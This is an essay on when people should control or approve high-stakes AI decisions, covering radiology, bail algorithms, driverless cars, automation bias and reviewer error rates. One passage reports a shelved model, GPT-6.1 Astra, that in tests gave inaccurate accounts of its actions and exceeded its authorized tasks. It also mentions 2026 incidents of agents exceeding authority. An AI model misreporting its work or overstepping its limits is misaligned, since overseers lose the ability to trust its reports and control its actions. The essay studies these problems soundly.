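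England is starting a larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

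### Doctors with a language model

A language model's advice doesn't necessarily help a doctor. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors with GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, even though it could outscore them by 16 points on its own. In terms of the scan example, they settled too few disagreements in the model's favour. The result doesn't show that a hospital could do without doctors, because somebody had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to include in the written cases, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

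Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but may have missed others, having selected the studies alone and without aiming for a complete list. The trial tested a model that is now several generations old.

AI has helped doctors more in narrow detection tasks. In one trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, software marked possible growths on the screen as the doctor worked. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. One possible reason AI has helped more with detection than with diagnosis is that a doctor can check a mark by looking at that spot, but has to go through the whole case again to check a diagnosis.

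### A "cybernetic teammate" at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, written by one of the researchers for One Useful Thing, describes the best-known field experiment on AI and teamwork, which took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The 776 participants were specialists in either commercial work or research and development, and most were very experienced. In one-day workshops, they developed ideas for their own business units, such as baby products and grooming. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs with one specialist of each kind. Half of each group had GPT-4 or GPT-4o, along with training and a set of prompts.

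At least two expert judges rated each solution. The table gives the improvement over people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Who did the work | Improvement in quality |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person to someone who already had AI did not significantly change average quality. But pairs with AI were more likely to produce solutions in the top 10%, which would matter to a company that only needs one very good idea. People with AI also took 12 to 16% less time, and their proposals depended less on their speciality. Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial staff mostly proposed market-focused ones.

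The experiment supports the claim that AI can replace some of what a human colleague contributes. It can't show complementarity, because it didn't test the AI alone. The researchers could have run their own prompts through GPT-4 without an employee and given the output to the same judges. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.37 came from the specialists' ten years at the company. The solutions written with AI were also much longer and more detailed, and the judges may have rewarded that.

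### Chess, and systems that keep improving

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that kept getting stronger. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010), he described a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters with strong computers took part, but two American amateurs running three computers at once won.

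Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, what he found more remarkable, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Writers on business and technology have often repeated this as a general lesson about people and AI. The amateurs did win, but a single tournament can't show that their process was the reason. The comparison with a computer alone also depended on how good computers were in 2005.

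Chess programs have become much stronger since then. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind tested AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time, and didn't lose any. Programs that run on a phone can now beat any human player. A person who overrules one in an ordinary position is usually making a mistake.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and may use computers, is the nearest thing to a continuing test of whether people improve on a computer's decisions. Most games between its top players now end in draws, which suggests that a player rarely gains much over an opponent with similar programs. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because two nearly perfect players may draw even if human judgment improves their play.

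The scan example shows why an advantage like the one in 2005 can disappear. Suppose a new version of the system is right on 97 scans and the radiologist is still right on 80. If both are wrong on one scan, the radiologist alone is right on 2 and the system alone on 19. The pair now beats the system only if it settles at least 20 of their 21 disagreements correctly, and it can gain at most two scans. The radiologist is as accurate as before, but the system now makes far fewer errors that she can correct.

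Medicine may not follow the same course as chess in every respect. Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, while a radiologist may know things about the patient that never reach the system. Improvements in the system also don't always reduce the errors that it and the radiologist make together. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares a newer version of a mammography system with the older one used in the MASAI trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the screening had not found, the share stayed at about 45%. The upgrade therefore helped the system flag more of the cancers that radiologists already found, but it offered little extra help with the ones they missed. Some of those may not have been visible at the time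 of screening.

The person's skill can change as well. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. A before-and-after comparison like this can't rule out other causes. If a radiologist did lose skill in the same way, there would be fewer scans that only she gets right, even if the system didn't improve.

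## Why keep a person in control of high-stakes decisions?

High-stakes decisions are those that can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health or livelihood, or that are hard to reverse. There are good reasons for people to control whether and how an organisation uses AI for these decisions. The reasons for a person to approve each one are weaker and depend more on the case.

A hospital can have either kind of control without the other. Its directors might choose which scans the scan-reading system may handle, test it every month and switch it off if it does badly, while the system books biopsies by itself. Or a radiologist might approve every biopsy at a hospital whose directors don't know how the system works and can't get out of the contract for five years.

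Six arguments for human control come up most often. Most of them would still matter if the system alone were more accurate on average than the radiologist, whether the radiologist worked alone or with the system.

### Someone must answer for harm

People normally blame an operator for what a machine does if she knew how it would behave and could have stopped it. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that this standard doesn't work for machines that keep learning while in use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so neither has enough control over it to deserve the blame. He thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that ordinary ideas of responsibility can't fill.

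Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He asked who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that chooses its own targets. The programmers can't foresee its choices, the commander who sends it can't control them, and nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

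But the commander chose to send out a weapon whose targets he couldn't predict, and he can answer for that choice. In civilian life, an organisation can also be liable for a system's mistakes, as employers are for their staff's. *Who is responsible when AI makes a mistake?* describes Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. Liability determines who pays compensation, but blame is harder to assign. If a hospital tested its system thoroughly and the system still missed a tumour, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. But the same can be true when a well-tested medicine causes harm, and few people would ban medicines for that reason.

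Many companies have not decided who would answer for an AI system's mistakes. In October 2026, Wharton Human-AI Research, a group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the consultancy GBK Collective published *The Adaptive Advantage*, a survey of business leaders. It had more than 1,000 respondents, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* About a quarter would hold the employee using the AI responsible for a consequential error, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure. The leaders might agree more about a particular case if they knew what had gone wrong.

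Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the survey, adds that 48% of managers let AI do work but require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI only for drafts or suggestions. Most of these managers therefore keep a person in the decision, but they disagree about who is responsible for it. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the survey report, says that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often answer that they have never thought about it.

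People closer to the technology have firmer expectations about who will be blamed when an AI agent fails. In a May 2026 survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers in the United States, three in four expected IT leadership to take the blame if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, according to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026). The polling company Censuswide ran the survey for Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents. In a survey of workers by the software company Asana, 39% said that nobody was responsible for an agent's failure or that they didn't know who was, according to Startups Magazine.

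Keeping a person in control gives people someone to blame for a mistake, but it may be the wrong person. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research on mistakes for which two teammates were jointly responsible. People held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In other research, people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake merely because the machine had a manual mode. A radiologist who approves two hundred bookings in an afternoon could therefore be blamed for an error she had no real chance of spotting. The effect may depend on the setting, since some of the managers who read about ALEX-3 held themselves less responsible than those who read about a tool.

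### People deserve reasons and an appeal

When a court denies someone bail or an insurer refuses to cover their treatment, that person may want to know why, correct a mistake in the file and ask somebody to reconsider. A human decision-maker can listen to circumstances that the forms don't cover. Some people also feel that a machine fails to treat them as individuals when it judges them by comparing them with past cases.

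In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a right to have a person rather than a machine make a decision: people are more accurate across the population, those affected have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and machine decisions harm third parties. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, so that it also covers due process, privacy and discrimination.

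Much of the strength of Huq's argument comes from comparing machines with real officials instead of ideal ones. A caseworker with ten minutes for each file may copy a standard paragraph into every refusal. Juries in American criminal trials normally give no reasons for their verdicts. Even an official who sincerely explains a decision may be wrong about what influenced it.

A system can be right about a group and wrong about one of its members. Suppose a well-calibrated system estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 20% risk of missing their court date. About 20 of them will miss it, but the scores can't show which 20. If one defendant has that score only because the court confused his record with that of another man of the same name, better calibration won't help him. He needs someone who can look at the record and has the authority to change the result.

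That argument supports an appeal to a human, which is a weaker claim than the one Huq rejects because the first decision could still be automatic. A reviewer who only runs the same system again is not providing an appeal. People with time, money and good English are more likely to appeal, and an appeal comes too late for someone who has already had an unnecessary operation.

### Models can fail on unfamiliar cases

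An AI model learns patterns from past cases. If a new case differs from them in some important way, the patterns may not hold, but the model can still give a confident answer. For example, if a patient has a new kind of implant that looks like a tumour on the scan, the model might report a tumour, whereas a radiologist can ask the patient about it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) cite a nuclear false alarm in their case against full autonomy, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. By their account, American computers in 1980 falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack. The article they cite is about a similar alarm in 1979, which began when data from a training exercise reached the live warning system. Neither alarm came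 from a machine-learning model. People caught the errors because they had a second source of information and a few minutes to consult it, but a person who approves a machine's decisions may lack that information or time.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Almost any human driver would have known not to move after that, but the car's software misjudged the type of collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

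People also do badly in unfamiliar situations, particularly when they have only seconds to react. Designers can have a system refer just its low-confidence cases to a person, as Hemmer and colleagues did with images. This works if the system can detect which cases it is likely to get wrong. The Cruise car could not, and a scan-reading system that labels an implant a tumour with high confidence won't refer the scan either. A hospital can reduce this risk with fixed rules, such as sending every patient with an implant to a radiologist, but only for the kinds of case that somebody has thought of.

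### One error can repeat in every case

Different radiologists make different mistakes, while copies of the same software all make the same ones. Suppose 100 radiologists each read 100 scans, and five scans in each batch show a rare type of tumour. If each radiologist has a 1% chance of being unable to recognise that type, on average one of them will be unable to, and the hospital will miss five tumours. Now suppose one system reads all 10,000 scans and has the same 1% chance of being unable to recognise the tumour. The hospital will still miss five tumours on average, but it has a 99% chance of missing none and a 1% chance of missing all 500. A hospital that wants above all to avoid a disaster therefore has reason to prefer the radiologists.

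The same kind of error can spread quickly through ordinary business software. Entrepreneur retells two cases described by Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. An employee at an American retailer set up an AI system to handle customers' emails, with a mistake in its instructions. In less than six hours, over 18,000 customers received emails that wrongly announced a refund or a cancelled order. At an electronics company, a faulty instruction listed a leading product at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 people ordered it. In both cases a person made the original mistake, and the software spread it to many customers. Walter did not name either company, and Teramind benefits when employers worry about such mistakes.

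Human errors can also repeat, because doctors who trained from the same textbook share its mistakes, and officials may share a prejudice. These errors are often harder to find and correct than software errors. A hospital that discovers a blind spot in its software can fix every copy in a day, while retraining 100 radiologists takes months and might not work on all of them. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. Fast repair helps when somebody notices the error early, but it helps less when the results take years to appear, as with a missed cancer.

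### Nobody can yet assure how advanced AI will behave

Engineers can test a lift or a scanner until they know how it behaves in nearly every situation, but they can't yet do this for an AI agent that can use many programs and plan its own steps. Mitchell and her colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face describe five levels of AI agent. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which functions to run, when and how, but its developers have written all of them. At the highest, the "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

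The paper compares the benefits and risks of AI agents for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and equity, and argues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Its main concern is safety, because steps that look harmless on their own can combine into something dangerous, and an agent that writes its own code might get around a guardrail. It is more positive about semi-autonomous agents that stay within limits.

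Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, product descriptions, surveys and news articles, and sorted the risks by reasoning about them, without measuring how much risk each level of autonomy adds. Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is also hard to reconcile with their finding that agents may become more helpful and efficient as autonomy rises. Full autonomy is also hard to identify in practice. Coding agents already write and run new code, usually within permissions that a person has set, and whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how effectively those permissions limit it.

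Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" in a much narrower sense than "fully automated". A system that books biopsies without approval could rank well below their top level of autonomy, because it only uses functions that its developers wrote. Mitchell and colleagues therefore don't argue that a person must approve every booking.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows the problem of assurance in practice. The company shelved the model in September 2026, after planning to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back. The decision followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded the authority people had given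 them.

A person who approves an agent's work step by step relies partly on the agent's own account of what it did. If that account is wrong, her approval may not prevent harm. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by not releasing it. But the company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. It also didn't say publicly which two safety evaluations Astra had done worse on than its predecessor, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes, so outsiders can't easily judge how close the decision was.

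Nobody can guarantee how a person will behave either. Hospitals let junior doctors operate because supervisors have watched them work, and a test record can give similar reason to trust software with a narrow job. If a program can only return a risk score, its mistakes are limited to wrong scores. This argument is weaker for general-purpose agents, because tests can cover only a small part of what they might do. A good record also may not carry over to the next version, as Astra's results show.

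### People who stop deciding lose skill and power

A radiologist who rarely reads a scan without help may get worse at it, as the doctors in the colonoscopy study may have done. If she does, she can't correct the system or take over when it fails. In Wharton's 2025 survey, 43% of business leaders also warned of "skill atrophy" (Business Wire, 2025), though this figure reflects their opinions and not a measurement of anyone's skill.

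Handing work and decisions to AI could weaken people's power across whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work and made most of the decisions, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen even if every system did exactly as its owner asked.

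Pilots practise in simulators to keep up skills they seldom use, and a hospital could do something similar by having its radiologists read one scan in ten without the AI system. That would take time, but far less than having them read every scan unaided. Some skills may also be safe to lose. Most drivers get by even though few can still find their way across a country with a paper map.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is harder to answer because nobody has yet seen the situation they describe. Still, individual approvals would do little to prevent it. A radiologist who clicks "approve" gives neither her patients nor voters any influence over the hospital. Human discretion can also be a form of power over others. A claimant might have more control over her life under published rules that a computer applies to everyone than under an official who can refuse her because he dislikes her accent.

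### Consistency and speed

People can treat similar cases very differently. In "Refugee Roulette" (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared US asylum decisions. A Colombian applicant in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building, a difference too large to defend as sensitivity to individual circumstances.

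A system with fixed rules would give both applicants the same answer. Mitchell and colleagues accept that AI agents don't get hungry or tired, but point out that many contain language models, which can answer the same question differently at different times. An agency that wants consistent answers therefore has to test for consistency, and a simpler program may work better than a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that treating everyone alike can be unfair to people who need more help.

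Some decisions also leave no time for approval. The system that pulls American fighter aircraft away from the ground works because it doesn't wait for the pilot. Delay does harm in slower decisions too. A person who waits six weeks for an official to approve a disability payment may fall behind with the rent, even if the official decides correctly.

### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

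The best-known evidence that software could improve on high-stakes human decisions comes from bail decisions. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 New York City cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

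Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court. In a simulation, the algorithm cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

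These results are hard to verify, because nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have returned to court. Judges also see things in the courtroom that aren't in the data. If a judge jailed a young man because he shouted that he would never come back, the algorithm might wrongly count him as safe to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. In a simplified version, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The court assigns cases almost at random, so the two groups of defendants should be similar. The researchers start with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behavior they know, and the algorithm picks the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people released, as with the strict judge, and the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have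 done. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better, which is what the researchers found.

But the method only tests which additional people to jail, not which jailed people a court could safely have released. For the 41.9% figure, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. They still found gains under less favourable assumptions, though smaller ones. They also found that an algorithm trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges. This suggests that what judges pick up in the courtroom often misleads them, or that their decisions vary for no good reason.

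The algorithm's better ranking of defendants is strong evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a court handed the decision over, because no court used the algorithm in the study. Someone also has to choose how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed court date, which the algorithm doesn't determine and which affects every defendant.

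### Crashes without a driver

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provide evidence from real use. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers. The taxis had fewer crashes per mile that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for the taxis.

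Waymo employees wrote the paper, though journal reviewers examined it and American companies must report such crashes to the government. Comparing the taxis with human drivers is also difficult, because people don't report every minor crash and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. The 56.7 million miles driven are still too few to compare deaths, since Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles. The results also cover only Waymo's cars, so a regulator could not have used them to conclude that Cruise's were safe.

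Even so, driverless cars are the strongest case for automating a high-stakes task that people have done for a century. Requiring a person to approve each turn or stop would make the car useless and probably more dangerous. But people still decide where Waymo may operate, and a regulator can take its cars off the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the San Francisco accident.

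### Which decisions need a person?

Several of the six arguments give people a reason to control the system but not to approve each decision.

| Argument | Does it support control over the system's use? | Does it support control over each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for harm | Yes | No, except perhaps for killing in war |
| People deserve reasons and an appeal | Yes, since someone must set up the appeal | Only when a person contests the decision, or when an appeal would come too late |
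| Models can fail on unfamiliar cases | Yes | Only in unfamiliar cases, if a person has time and separate information |
| One error can repeat | Yes | No |
| Nobody can assure how advanced AI behaves | Yes | Weakly, because the person may depend on the agent's own account |
| People lose skill and power | Yes | Only in enough cases to keep up the skill |

Responsibility is the clearest example. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She holds the executive who approves an agent's role responsible for how that role is designed, while an employee who reviews one case answers only for what they can decide. A quarter of the experts on a panel described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* likewise rejected the idea that agents need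 new methods of accountability, and warned that it could distract from holding people and organisations accountable. A hospital could name one director who answers for the scan-reading system and can switch it off, without needing her to review any scans.

People don't need to approve every case to catch repeated errors either, because a small sample is likely to include one. At ten seconds each, checking all 18,000 emails would have taken an employee at Walter's retailer 50 hours. Checking the first 50 would have taken about eight minutes and would probably have exposed the mistake. The retailer could also have limited the system to a few hundred emails until someone had checked the results.

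Having a person approve each decision makes most sense when a mistake is hard to undo, the person can find out something the system doesn't know, and she has time to do so. Decisions to perform a biopsy or jail someone meet the first condition and often the other two. Braking to avoid a child in the road meets only the first. Even when a decision meets all three conditions, the person may not exercise control, because reviewers often approve what a machine recommends.

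One answer to a question can also need a person's decision even when the opposite answer doesn't. A court could let a system release low-risk defendants within the hour, while only a judge could send someone to jail. The system would make favourable decisions quickly and consistently, and any defendant who might be jailed could be heard by a person. The court would also see how more defendants behave after release, leaving fewer whose behaviour it has to guess.

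## Does a person in the loop actually control the decision?

A person in the loop often does not control the decision. A reviewer who must approve every decision can stop any of them, but many reviewers approve almost everything, and those who do step in may overturn good decisions as well as bad ones. Meaningful human control means that a person has the information, time, ability and authority to change the outcome, and an "approve" button gives them only the authority.

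### Why reviewers miss errors

Engineers usually automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then they ask a person to check the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers in process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, automate the parts of the job they understand and leave the operator with the rare and difficult cases. Because the machine handles everything else, the operator gets little practice, so their skills fade and they are slow to recall knowledge they seldom use. Faults take more skill than usual to handle, but by the time one occurs, someone who once ran the plant by hand may be almost a beginner again.

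The operator also starts without a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must act within seconds can't do that. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had never trained to fly by hand at that altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

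Watching for faults is no easier than taking over. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task". If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator can't rely on that judgement to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept.

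That conclusion is too strong, because a less accurate radiologist can still correct some of the system's errors, as in the example of the 100 scans. But rare errors are hard to spot even for someone who looks at every case. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves.

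Automation bias can lead even an attentive reviewer to follow a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this bias from complacency, in which people miss errors because they have stopped checking properly. The paper's example of a failed review comes from early in the Iraq war, when American soldiers did not veto automated Patriot missile attacks that killed British and American pilots.

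Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

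More recent experiments support the same conclusion. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a language model scored 85% on written cases, while those who received wrong advice in half of the cases scored 73%. In a hiring experiment the same year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose the recommended candidates up to 90% of the time. The choices in both experiments were simulated, so participants had less reason to be careful than a doctor treating a patient or a manager filling a vacancy.

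However, real reviewers often have less time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, notes that the people who check automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

Approval may also be the safer choice for the reviewer. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can point to the system, but if she wrongly overrules it, the mistake is hers alone. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's risk predictions did not, so the judges weren't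 just responding to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a judge in a hurry might also find a recommendation easier to use than a score.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can also reject advice they should have taken. According to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), operators who disagree with an automated system commonly ignore it and rely on their own judgement, even though the system may be better at the task.

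Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims for disability benefit and gets 20 of them wrong. An official reviews all 1,000 decisions. She corrects half of the errors, which leaves 10, but she also overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20. The agency has paid for a review that raised the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 30.

A general rule needs three quantities:

- e is the system's error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong.
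- c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- f is the share of correct decisions that she overturns.

For each decision the system makes, review removes c × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). It reduces the total only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so review adds more errors than it removes. To break even, the official could overturn only about 1% of the correct decisions. Even if she caught all 20 errors, overturning 2% of the correct decisions would leave almost as many errors as the system made alone.

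The inequality is equivalent to e > f ÷ (c + f). With this official's figures, review helps only if the system gets more than about 3.8% of its decisions wrong. The table shows how her review affects the decisions of systems with different error rates.

| System's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
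| 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The same official who improves a poor system's decisions would make a good system's decisions worse. If she overturned decisions at random, c would equal f, and she would help only if the system were wrong more than half the time.

The calculation assumes that each claim has two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong decision always produces the right one. It also counts all errors equally. If each error she catches does k times as much harm as each one she adds, the condition becomes k × c × e > f × (1 − e), and in the example k would have to be about 2. An agency might reasonably think that wrongly refusing a disabled person's claim is more than twice as bad as wrongly paying one. It could then have her review only the refusals, so that she can't turn a correct payment into a wrongful refusal.

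### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Few organisations know how often their reviewers are right to intervene. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated this for 62 bail judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, so they were not simply approving its recommendations.

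A judge who wants to jail fewer people than the algorithm recommends will see more missed court dates, even if she is just as good at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the 83 with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead. As in the New York bail study, outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, and the court assigned judges almost at random. This let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes from those of more lenient judges, extending the trend to a point where every defendant with a low enough score goes free.

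On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been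 arrested for a serious violent offence.

These results depend on how the researchers filled in the missing outcomes. Without the random assignment of judges, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The findings held up under several ways of extending the trend and several definitions of misconduct. A different court might get different results, because these judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned each defendant for half an hour would have more to add.

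The pattern also appears outside courts. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode the results of a hiring test ended up with worse employees.

### Policies that rely on review, and the people they blame

Many governments nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against a bad algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress an official's freedom to overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the resulting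 harm.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A public body could still approve a bad system, and the process would take time that a small agency may not have. But the demand for evidence is sound even without the rest of the proposal. If an agency had to estimate c and f before hiring reviewers, it might find that adding them would increase its errors.

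When review fails, the reviewer often takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

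One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. A misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that began the accident and had kept the reactor running. The *Los Angeles Times* still blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

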